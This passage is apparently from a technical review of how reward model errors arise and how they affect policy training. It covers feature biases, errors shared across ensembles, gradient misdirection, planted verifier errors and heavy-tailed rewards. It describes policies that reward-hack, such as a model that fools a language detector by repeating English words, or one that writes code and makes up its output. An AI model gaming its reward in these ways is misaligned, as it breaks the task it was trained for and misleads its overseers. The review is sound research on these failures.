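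The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, of the same kind as Movva and colleagues', to look for patterns without relying on the 84 features. In PRISM, the pairs that needed the most memorization tended to have very short chosen responses, sometimes a single word. Another group of pairs, many of them about controversial political questions, had middling results whether or not the reward model had trained on them. The reward model may be weak on this topic, but disagreement between people could also produce this result, because the better answer to such a question often depends on the user's views.

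### Memorization goes to the easy pairs

Verhoeven and colleagues found that a reward model did better on pairs it had trained on when the user had more strongly preferred the chosen response. The strength of that preference made little difference on new pairs, except at the extremes. This is the opposite of what one might expect if the model learned general rules from clear cases and memorized only the difficult ones. The researchers suggest that widening the score gap on easy pairs is a safe way to reduce the training loss, even though it barely helps with new pairs.

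The training method partly explains the link between user margin and performance on seen pairs, because the researchers built the margin into the loss on PRISM. The same link appeared on Community Alignment, where the loss had no margin term, although the researchers had to estimate those margins from prompts that several users had answered. Memorizing close calls may not be better anyway, because if a close call comes down to one person's taste, remembering it won't help predict what the next person prefers.

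### From an imbalance in the data to a bias in the model

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models trained on the same public preference dataset, so they could compare the models' biases with the data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response was formatted as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

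The size of these imbalances doesn't predict where a reward model disagrees with people. List formatting has a larger imbalance than jargon, yet the models disagreed with people least about lists. The imbalance for jargon is only a few points, but the models chose the jargon-heavy version of a response in 47.5% of the counterfactual pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. They chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people. Averaged over all five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for one strong reward model. A slight imbalance in the labels may therefore become a strong preference in the model, but a correlation across five features can't show that the imbalance caused it.

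Changing the data is a better test. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. They left the preference labels unchanged, so the feature now appeared only in the rejected response. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, mixing in some ordinary pairs when the feature was lists or jargon. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for the second column of changes.

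| Feature | Change in how often models prefer it | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| List formatting | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Training on 1,000 targeted pairs for vagueness and 750 for jargon brought the models' preferences clearly closer to people's, as one would expect if each bias were a distinct fault. A single model trained on 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness improved on all three by nearly as much, and its score on the original RewardBench fell by only about 0.9%. The models had not favoured sycophancy or lists more than people did before this training, so training against those features overcorrected.

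On average, this kind of repair halved the gap between how often models and people preferred a feature, from 20.5 to 10.0 points, but reduced disagreement on individual pairs only from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement can persist as the gap shrinks because models and people can prefer a feature equally often but in different pairs. If a model and a group of people each choose the vague version in 40% of pairs, they could still disagree on as many as 80% of pairs.

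Some of the remaining disagreement must be noise in the human votes. The paper's agreement score counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. The score of 71.9% for length implies that only about 16% of the votes were unanimous, less than the 25% expected if each voter had tossed a coin, although some of the dissenting votes may have been ties. Many of the apparent errors on length are therefore disagreements with a very weak majority. For vagueness, which three of the researchers judged themselves, about 57% of the votes were unanimous.

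### Preferences that reverse between datasets

Movva and colleagues also found that the same feature can help a response in one dataset and hurt it in another. Flippant jokes raised a response's chance of winning on Reddit and LMArena but lowered it on HH-RLHF. LMArena's voters liked an informal tone, but PRISM's users disliked it more than any other feature compared. Refusing a request lowered the chance of winning by 31 percentage points on LMArena, while engaging with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14 points on HH-RLHF.

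Developers often combine several such datasets to train one reward model. Opposite preferences might cancel out, or the model might learn to apply each one to the kind of prompt it came with. In the second case, its bias would reverse with the topic, and an average over topics would hide it. Movva and colleagues raise the possibility of unexpected effects but did not train a model on a mixture to look for them.

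A reward model can also learn a preference that makes sense only for the prompts in its training data. In Community Alignment, emphasizing environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of being preferred by 34 points. Most annotators were politically centrist or left-leaning, and the researchers concluded from examples that sustainability was irrelevant to what people had asked. A reward model could apply the same penalty to questions where sustainability is relevant, and a test set drawn from the same data would contain few pairs that expose the error.

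Annotators can express a preference about a property only if the responses differ in it. PRISM's responses vary mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer, while Community Alignment's vary more in content and values. A reward model trained on only one of these datasets gets little training signal about the differences found mainly in the other, and its errors on those differences could look scattered even though they share a cause.

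The LMArena preference against refusals shows how much a small, describable part of the data can matter. Many of the pairs contained a proper refusal and an unsafe answer, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe one. A reward model trained on these votes scored 8.9% on the Safety subset of RewardBench 2, far below the 25% expected from random scores. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, the score rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss on the other subsets. This is strong evidence that these labels caused much of the failure. But the model may only have learned to favour refusals in general, which is enough to do well on the Safety subset.

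## Which errors different reward models share

Another way to trace a reward model's errors is to train it several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which sets arbitrary choices such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. If only one run makes an error, the data alone did not cause it. An error that appears in every run must come from something the runs share, such as the preference data, the underlying language model's training text, or the architecture.

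Reward models can also appear to share an error when the benchmark's label is wrong, because every model that judges the item correctly is marked wrong. This is probably a minor cause on the original RewardBench. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), three annotators checked 50 items that ten top reward models often failed, and the majority agreed with the benchmark's label on 98% of them.

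### Twenty-five reward models per task

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran the first experiment of this kind in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of text each one saw. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model into a reward model five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. Two tasks used preference pairs, one for summaries of Reddit posts and one for an assistant's replies. In the third, the reward models judged whether a summary was factually consistent with its source.

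On held-out data similar to the training data, the 25 models had nearly the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 1.2 points. The differences appeared when each model chose the best of 16 responses to a prompt, where two models choosing at random would agree 6% of the time. On the two preference tasks, models with different pretraining seeds chose the same response only 39% to 45% of the time. Models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed did so 55% to 70% of the time.

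A different choice isn't always an error, since two of the 16 responses may be equally good. Checking how highly other reward models score the chosen response is more informative. On Reddit summaries, the largest models scored their top choice among 64 candidates 2.21 points above an average response. Other models with the same pretraining scored those choices 1.96 points above average, and models with different pretraining scored them 1.68 points above. About a quarter of the apparent gain disappears when a model with different pretraining does the scoring. The share was a fifth for the smallest models, so it did not shrink with size. The remaining three quarters combine real improvement with whatever errors all the models share, and this comparison can't separate the two.

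Agreement between the reward models fell further as reinforcement learning went on, especially when the penalty for leaving the reference policy was weak and the reward models had different pretraining. The researchers measured this by sampling five summaries per prompt from the policy every 2,000 steps and comparing how the reward models ranked them. Preference data provide little information about responses unlike those they contain, so the models score such responses differently.

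*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example of this, in which a simulated agent earns reward for staying in one of two rooms. The training data rarely covered the other room, and individual reward networks mistakenly gave high scores to places there. Averaging five networks reduced these scores.

### What averaging can repair

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, in the hope that their errors cancel. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how far this can go. Suppose the error of model $j$ on a response is $e_j = c + u_j$, where $c$ is the same for every model and the private parts $u_j$ are independent, with equal variance. The average of $J$ models then has an error variance of

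$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}.$$

If both parts have variance 1, a single model has an error variance of 2. Averaging five models lowers it to 1.2, and adding more can't lower it below 1. Disagreement between the models depends only on $u$, which limits its use as a warning sign during training.

Eisenstein and colleagues tried four ways of combining scores from five reward models: the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation. The last two are conservative, because a response scores well only if no model gives it a very low score. The median and the minimum need scores on a common scale. Each model's scores for a prompt are fixed only up to a constant, so one model might score every response two points too low and always supply the minimum. The researchers therefore added a small term to the training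 loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

The table shows how often the response chosen by best-of-n beat one from the starting policy, according to a larger reward model trained on the same data. The ensembles use the mean, which usually did about as well as any other rule.

| Task and reward model size | Single model (%) | Five fine-tuning seeds (%) | Five pretraining seeds (%) |
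|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220M | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
| Reddit summaries, 770M | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| Reddit summaries, 3B | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Assistant replies, 220M | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Assistant replies, 770M | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Assistant replies, 3B | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

Varying the pretraining seed helped more in every row, which would be expected if models with different pretraining seeds share fewer errors. The larger reward model may share some faults with the ensembles it was used to evaluate, so the researchers also used PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on the preference data. PaLM 2 also rated single models significantly worse on both tasks, but its ratings of the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on assistant replies.

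In reinforcement learning, ensembles delayed the damage but did not prevent it. For the smallest reward models on assistant replies, the penalty coefficient was lowered from 0.05 to 0.025. The policy's score under the larger reward model then fell from 1.03 to −0.35 when a single model supplied the reward, and from 1.75 to 1.22 when an ensemble of five pretraining seeds did.

Pretraining a separate language model for each member of an ensemble is expensive. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists cheaper designs, such as putting several scoring layers on one shared network or averaging the weights of separately trained reward models. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten scoring layers on one Gemma network were trained on the same data, yet their scores for the same responses differed substantially, and not just by a constant offset. But averaging members that start from one pretrained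 model can't remove the errors they all inherit from it.

### Faults that survived the ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues also found five ways in which the trained policies had moved far from both the starting policy and the preference data. The ensembles prevented none of them.

The share of assistant replies written as lists rose to about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the post. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes them harder to contradict.

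A short rule describes each of these faults, so they are feature biases. The preference data partly explain length and copying, because annotators slightly favoured both and training amplified the preference. The data don't explain lists. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that a policy can move so far from the training data that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The researchers looked for dramatic changes that a simple statistic could measure, so they would have missed a shared error with no visible pattern. Their examples therefore don't show that shared errors are usually describable.

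An ensemble can still be exploited even when its members come from different model families. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on the average judgement of four language models from different families. The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, but accuracy on school mathematics eventually fell while the reward kept rising. One of the four evaluators was the policy itself, which may have made the average easier to exploit.

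### Ten reward models and every possible word

The T5 models are small and old by current standards. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) compares ten leading open reward models built on Llama and Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary (128,000 to 256,000 tokens) as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The optimal tokens are the highest-scoring answers, and the pessimal tokens are the lowest-scoring.

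Two models from the same developer produced quite different rankings. The one built on Gemma ranked variants of "love" highest and slurs and words for violence lowest. The one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first, and code fragments filled much of the bottom of its list.

The researchers compared the models with people using data from a website where visitors choose between two items from Wikipedia, which can be things, people or concepts. About 12,500 visitors had made 1.8 million choices among roughly 7,500 items. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking.

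Ignoring ties, these averages imply that a reward model disagrees with people on the order of 35.5% of pairs, and that two reward models disagree with each other on 22.5%. So when one model departs from the human order, a second does too about 68% of the time, compared with about 36% if their departures were independent. Most of the apparent error is therefore shared. Some of it may not be error, since the visitors saw pictures, were not a representative sample, and answered a slightly different question. Eight of the ten models come from three developers.

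Compared with people, the models undervalued sexual topics and some references to identity groups. "Black people" was about 203rd in the human ranking and 6,591st in the average model ranking. The researchers suspect this is because such terms appear mostly in rejected responses in the training data. Most of the models also scored common words higher than rare ones, but after controlling for how positive each word is, the effect was significant in only two to eight of the ten models, depending on the question. Other preferences were specific to individual models. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another "Gödel, Escher, Bach".

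### Biases from the base model

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" could come from the language models that the reward models were built on. In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the same ten reward models on words that psychologists had sorted into agency (such as "success" and "freedom") and communion (such as "love" and "family"). Across 27 positively worded questions, models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than models built on Gemma did, while models built on Gemma ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing ever.

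The language models showed the same difference before anyone had turned them into reward models. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives the reward that would turn one language model, $\pi_1$, into another, $\pi_2$:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x).$$

The researchers weighted this log-ratio by how probable each token was, so that tokens neither model would produce didn't dominate. When they took the ratio from a small Gemma model to a small Llama model, "Freedom" had the highest implied reward of any token and "Love" had the second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models they tried.

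They then trained reward models on both bases with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Roughly 100,000 pairs largely removed the difference between Llama and Gemma, but models built on Qwen still differed from both at that point. These differences must come from the base model, since the data was identical. It is less clear whether they are errors, because nobody has established the right ranking of love and freedom. But the differences do show that a preference can be common in one family of reward models and absent from another, which a comparison of seeds within one family would miss.

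The base model's share of the overall disagreement is uncertain. In the ten-model comparison, base model alone accounted for 27% of the variation in how similar two models' rankings were, but it added very little once the analysis included the models' positions on the RewardBench leaderboard. Base model and leaderboard position are hard to separate with ten models, because the three large Gemma models were all near the top. Some biases also appear across model families. Fein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models preferred the style of one Qwen model.

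### More accurate models can share more errors

Studies of general language models suggest that better models have more errors in common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines questions that two models both get wrong. On one leaderboard, the two models gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. The overlap was greater for more accurate models and for models from the same developer.

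Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested language models as judges of response pairs, a task much closer to a reward model's. Ten judges made from five open models had an average error correlation $\bar\rho$ of 0.21. The number of independent judges that would give an equally precise average is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho},$$

or about 3.5. For three frontier judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which were right 92% of the time on average, the correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth 1.4 independent judges.

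Differences in item difficulty don't seem to explain this, because adjusting for how often the open models failed each item left the correlation between frontier judges almost unchanged. Wrong labels could explain some of it. If judges are wrong on only 8% of items, 2% bad labels could account for a quarter of their apparent errors, and good judges would tend to share all of those. But the three frontier judges' errors were just as strongly correlated (0.60) on a safety dataset where their accuracy was only 71%.

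Afrin and Shihab found similar overlap among reward models, with four equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. In a separate test on school mathematics, averaging five reward models picked a correct solution from 32 candidates 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single model did. None of the more complex ways of combining them clearly beat the plain mean. The policy solved only 3% of problems per attempt, so the test is weak evidence about stronger policies.

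High agreement between reward models is therefore weak evidence that they are right. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) makes the same point about validating a new reward model by its agreement with existing ones, since models trained on preference data can all reward sycophancy.

### Private errors can still follow a rule

Whether an error depends on the seed is a separate question from whether it follows a describable pattern. Suppose five reward models each misorder 2,500 of 10,000 pairs. If each model favours something different, such as long answers, short answers or jargon, most errors would be unique to one model, but each model's errors could be described in a single sentence. Alternatively, all five might misorder the same 2,500 pairs because they learned from the same wrong labels, and those pairs might have nothing else in common.

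Some real reward models have learned rules that others don't share. In tests by Fein and colleagues, the older DeBERTa model and the newer models had opposite biases about padding and the order of options. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes an automated search for bad responses that a chosen reward model scores highly. The search found different weaknesses in three leading models. Responses that fooled one Nemotron reward model did not fool the other, and attacks on a Skywork model transferred only weakly. The search uses a second reward model to select attacks, so it may favour faults that only one model has.

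An ensemble can dilute a rule that only one of its reward models has learned, even if nobody has identified the rule. A developer with only one reward model would have to find the rule before correcting for it. Eisenstein and colleagues did not examine what the errors private to each of their T5 models had in common. The quarter of the apparent gain that was missing from other models' scores could come from scattered mistakes, a different simple bias in each model, or both.

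## How scattered and shared errors act on policy training

Each step of reinforcement learning updates a policy's single set of weights using the sum of the gradients from hundreds of prompts. The effect of a wrong score on one prompt therefore depends mainly on how it combines with wrong scores on other prompts. Unrelated errors largely cancel, but errors that share a bias, such as favouring short answers, reinforce one another. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, express this idea as a formula and measure the effect.

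### Splitting an update in two

In the training method they study, the policy writes several responses to each prompt, and a response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for that prompt. Each response also has a gradient, the direction to move the weights to make that response more likely. The prompt's gradient is the sum of its responses' gradients, each multiplied by that response's advantage. The update is the sum of the prompt gradients over all $B$ prompts in the batch.

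Let $G$ be the update that correct rewards would give and $\tilde G$ the update from flawed rewards on the same responses. The flawed update splits into a part along $G$ and a part perpendicular to it:

$$\tilde G = (1-\beta)\,G + E_\perp.$$

The number $\beta$ measures shrinkage. Shrinkage alone makes the policy take a smaller step in the right direction, much as a lower learning rate would. The perpendicular part $E_\perp$ is misdirection, and its relative size is $R_\perp = \lVert E_\perp\rVert / \lVert G\rVert$. The cosine between the two updates is

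$$\cos(\tilde G, G) = \frac{1-\beta}{\sqrt{(1-\beta)^2 + R_\perp^2}}.$$

The size of $R_\perp$ depends on how vectors add up. Take $B$ vectors with root-mean-square length $s$, and let $\rho$ be the average inner product between two different vectors, divided by $s^2$. Squaring the length of their sum produces $B$ terms that pair a vector with itself, which add up to $Bs^2$, and $B(B-1)$ cross terms, which average $\rho s^2$. So

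$$\Big\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i \Big\rVert^2 = B s^2\big(1 + (B-1)\rho\big).$$

If $\rho = 0$, the length of the sum grows in proportion to $\sqrt{B}$, as in a random walk. If $\rho$ is positive, the shared part makes up most of the sum once $B$ is well above $1/\rho$, and the length then grows in proportion to $B$.

Now suppose that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the prompts have wrong rewards. Let $s_e$ and $\rho_e$ be the typical length and the alignment of the perpendicular errors on those prompts, and $s_g$ and $\rho_g$ the same quantities for the correct gradients on all $B$ prompts. Applying the formula to both sums and dividing gives

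$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

With $\rho_e = 0$, the numerator stays fixed while the denominator grows with the batch, so misdirection vanishes whatever the error rate. With $\rho_e > 0$, both grow in proportion to $B$, and misdirection settles at a floor of

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}},$$

which no batch size can remove.

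This worked example uses $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\rho_g = 0.0079$, a value Wilson and colleagues measured, and assumes that errors and correct gradients have the same typical length. The coherent case uses $\rho_e = 0.0428$, which they measured for one kind of label error.

| Prompts in the batch | Misdirection, incoherent errors | Misdirection, coherent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
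| 4,096 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.47 |

An alignment of 0.04 means that two errors are nearly perpendicular, so someone comparing only a few of them would see no pattern. The alignment still matters because the correct gradients are even less aligned with one another.

A wrong reward also has little effect on its own prompt. In all three models tested, with batches of 64 to 128 prompts, a prompt's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the policy's output on that prompt. The rest came from other prompts through the shared weights.

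### Two ways to get 20% of the labels wrong

Wilson and colleagues tested the theory on 636 math problems, each with 16 responses from a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They calculated every response's gradient before any training, so they could then change the rewards and recalculate the update on the same text.

In one version, they flipped labels at random. If each label flips with probability $\varepsilon$, a reward of $r$ becomes $(1-2\varepsilon)r + \varepsilon$ on average. Subtracting the prompt's average removes the constant $\varepsilon$, so the expected update is the correct one multiplied by $1-2\varepsilon$. With 20% of labels flipped, the update should shrink to 60% of its length and keep its direction. In the other version, they flipped about the same number of labels based on response length, marking the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest incorrect ones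 right.

Even two correct updates from different sets of prompts are not parallel, because each prompt affects the update differently. The researchers therefore split the prompts into halves, compared updates across the halves, and divided out the sampling noise. The result estimates the cosine between the expected updates and can slightly exceed 1 by chance.

| Labels flipped | Cosine with correct update, random flips | Cosine, flips by length |
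|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

This is the clearest evidence that the error rate alone can't predict how errors affect training. At a 20% error rate, scattered errors left the direction of the update intact, while errors that followed one rule about length turned it about 73 degrees away from the correct direction.

The cosine of 0.287 is far below the roughly 0.91 that the worked example would suggest, with a misdirection of 0.47 and no shrinkage. One reason for the gap is that $\varepsilon$ is a share of prompts, while the experiment flipped 20% of responses. With 16 responses per prompt, those flips can touch nearly every prompt. Setting $\varepsilon = 1$ raises the floor to 2.3 and lowers the cosine to 0.39. Shrinkage lowers it further whenever there is some misdirection. The cosine can be negative, as it is at 30%, only if $\beta$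 exceeds 1, meaning that the errors outweigh the correct signal along that signal's direction.

The assumption that the gradients are equally large is also doubtful. Each response's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so longer responses will tend to have larger gradients, and the rule singles out responses by length.

Some naturally occurring errors behave like the random flips. When the right answers are unknown, a common substitute is to reward the answer the policy gives most often. On these problems, these majority votes mislabelled 7.5% of responses, but the errors were no more aligned than those of a random reward, and the cosine was 0.997. Across five models from two families, the cosine was always 1 within the margin of error.

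### A reward model with coherent errors

Wilson and colleagues also scored the same responses with a real reward model, GRM-Llama3.2-3B. Its errors were highly coherent, with an alignment of 0.054, higher than for the flips by length. Yet the cosine between its update and the correct one was 0.982 (95% interval 0.974 to 0.991), a real but small deviation of about 11 degrees.

Coherence, the degree to which errors agree with one another, is therefore not enough to make an update bad, because the damage also depends on the errors' size and direction. A reward model's systematic preference can be weak compared with its preference for correct answers. The model can also favour a property that correct answers usually have, in which case part of its error points along the correct update and only changes the size of the step.

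A reward for response length alone had less coherent errors than the reward model's (0.014), but its cosine was −0.415. Since reversing a reward reverses its update, the opposite length preference would have had a cosine of +0.415 on these problems. A single feature bias can therefore push a policy towards better or worse answers, depending on what accompanies that feature in the policy's responses.

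This evidence comes from one reward model, tested on mathematics problems with checkable answers and at a single point before training. Its errors could be larger in open-ended conversation, where it can rely less on correctness. The training runs in the paper used majority votes rather than the reward model and lasted only 26 steps. Even in those runs, updates that matched in direction did not produce equally good policies. After 20 steps, the majority answer was right on 84.5% of a set of held-out problems when training used correct labels and on 77.2% when it used majority votes, up from 74.7%. Over nine steps of the majority-vote run, the errors at different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward. Errors that align too weakly to notice in one batch may therefore still build up over a long run.

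### Full training runs with planted errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tracked the effects of deliberately introduced errors over whole training runs. They trained two language models to add and subtract decimals, using a program that marks each answer right or wrong, and corrupted the program in different ways. With correct marks, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

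Random flips slowed learning but barely changed final performance. Rejecting correct answers by a rule also only delayed learning, because the policy could learn to avoid whatever triggered the rejection. In an extreme version, the program rejected every answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to confuse the language detector by repeating English words.

Accepting wrong answers by a rule did lasting harm, but how much depended on the rule. When the program accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy rose and then levelled off too low. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to almost zero. The rules are equally simple and equally shared across prompts, but the policy wrote "Certainly" before otherwise normal working, whereas "python" led it to write code and then make up its output.

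Conditional advantage, the average correct advantage of the responses that contain the trigger, measures this difference. Common triggers led to collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage usually faded, because the correct part of the reward discouraged the responses that contained them.

Having fewer errors did not guarantee a better result. When the program accepted wrong answers within a set distance of the correct one, accuracy reached a plateau. Accepting only wrong answers on one side of the correct one roughly halved the range of errors but gave worse results, presumably because the remaining errors all pushed the policy in the same direction. These errors were deliberately simple and limited to one arithmetic task, whereas real reward models have many weaker preferences at once.

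*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, reaches a similar conclusion about the structure of errors but adds that random errors can also lower the final result when the training budget is fixed and a penalty limits drift. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) compared noise applied to single responses with noise applied to whole groups of responses at a rate of 10%, and found that group noise did less damage in two models. That would fit the idea that errors must agree across prompts to do harm, but most of the comparisons rest on one or two runs.

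### Errors that do no harm, and some that help

Within a single prompt, some errors matter much more than others. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort errors by what they do to a policy that learns by small gradient steps. In the simplest case, where responses share no features, the score that determines a response's probability changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big),$$

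where $\pi(y)$ is the response's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $V$ the policy's average reward. A response gains ground only if it beats the average, and it gains faster if it is already common.

| Error | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|
| A wrong score that is still below the policy's initial average | Benign: the response does not attract probability |
| A wrong score for a response the policy almost never writes | Benign: it has almost no influence |
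| A low score for a mediocre response that is more common than the best one | Beneficial: the policy doesn't get stuck on it |
| A bad response scored above the best one | Harmful: it can lead to reward hacking |
| A bad but common response scored above average, though below the best | Harmful: the policy can get stuck on it |

Some reward model errors can speed up training. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre response has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44, so the mediocre response gains at a rate of $0.30 \times 1.24 = 0.372$ and the best at $0.01 \times 1.44 = 0.014$. The mediocre response gains 26 times faster, and once the policy produces almost nothing else, the gradient nearly vanishes. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, only the best response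 gains. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily large amount of training time if the best response starts out rare enough.

A map of where a reward model makes errors doesn't necessarily show which errors affect policy training most. One topic could have many misordered pairs that hardly matter, because both responses score below what the policy already achieves. Another could have fewer errors that matter more, because they all involve common, mediocre answers.

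The researchers tested the idea with harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't count a misordered pair as an error if the worse response scores below the policy's average. They trained four small language models against each of 13 reward models, using another reward model as a proxy for true quality. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable responses didn't consistently help. The categories therefore explain only part of why some reward models train policies better than others.

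A second experiment used prompts with two checkable constraints. When one constraint was much easier for the policy to satisfy, giving half credit for each could lead the policy to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only full success let it learn both. In some other cases, however, half credit worked and rewarding only full success did not.

The theory assumes exact gradients and covers one prompt at a time, so it leaves out the cancellation between prompts that Wilson and colleagues describe. Its claim about rare responses also depends on the length of training, because a response's error stays negligible only if its initial probability is below a threshold that falls exponentially with training time.

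### Rare errors with extreme scores

An error can also matter because its score is extremely large. Developers usually rely on the KL penalty for drift to limit reward hacking. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed.

The reward can be written as true quality plus an error. The error is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$. In that case, a policy can produce responses with rewards above some huge threshold $t$ with probability $c/t$, for a constant $c$, and otherwise behave like its reference model. This raises the average reward by at least about $c$. As $t$ grows, the policy departs from the reference model less often, and the KL divergence between them shrinks to zero.

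For an invented example, let the reward exceed $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ under the reference model, and take $c = 10$.

| Threshold | How often the new policy exceeds it | Rise in average reward | KL divergence | Rényi divergence of order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 | 18.4 |

The new policy gains 15 points of reward with almost no increase in KL divergence. Its true quality is essentially the same as the reference model's, because it writes the same responses nearly all the time. If the tail were exponential instead, with probability $e^{-t}$, the same change would require about 10 units of KL divergence at either threshold to gain about 10 points of reward.

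The last column shows a possible remedy. Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average squared ratio of new to old probabilities, so it heavily penalizes making something extremely rare much more common. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting a divergence of this kind bounds the rise in reward for a broad family of heavy-tailed distributions.

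Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. They also checked whether real reward models have heavy tails. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 chatbot responses looked roughly normal, which is light-tailed. So did a smaller model's scores for random text, although Starling's were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores, but the highest-scoring one they found was only about two points above the chatbot's usual responses. It was also so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13 units of KL divergence, while raising the average reward by less than 0.03.

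This evidence is reassuring but limited. The researchers measured total scores because they had no direct way to measure errors, and both reward models are old. If a fault affects one response in 100,000, a sample of 16,000 would also have only a 15% chance of including an example of it.

Light tails are not enough for safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and they give an example where it fails. True quality follows a standard normal distribution. Responses with quality between −1 and 1 get a normally distributed error with mean zero and variance 4, and all others are scored correctly. Selecting for ever higher scores then returns almost only responses from the middle band, because large errors in that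 band produce high scores more often than high quality does. (The paper puts the limit of average quality at 0, but it works out at 1, the top of the band.) An error confined to responses of ordinary quality can therefore stop improvement even if it is light-tailed and averages zero.

### Why a single error can decide a best-of-n search

Best-of-n sampling picks the highest-scoring response to each prompt separately, so errors don't average out. A single overrated response can be selected even if the reward model makes no similar error on other prompts.

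Suppose that one response in 1,000 has an error large enough to outscore every sound response, and that these errors are unrelated across prompts. In a training batch of 256 prompts with 16 responses each, about four prompts will contain such a response. With the same figures as before and no coherence, the misdirection is 0.07, which turns the update by about four degrees. In best-of-1,000 sampling, the chance that a prompt's candidates include at least one such response is

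$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%,$$

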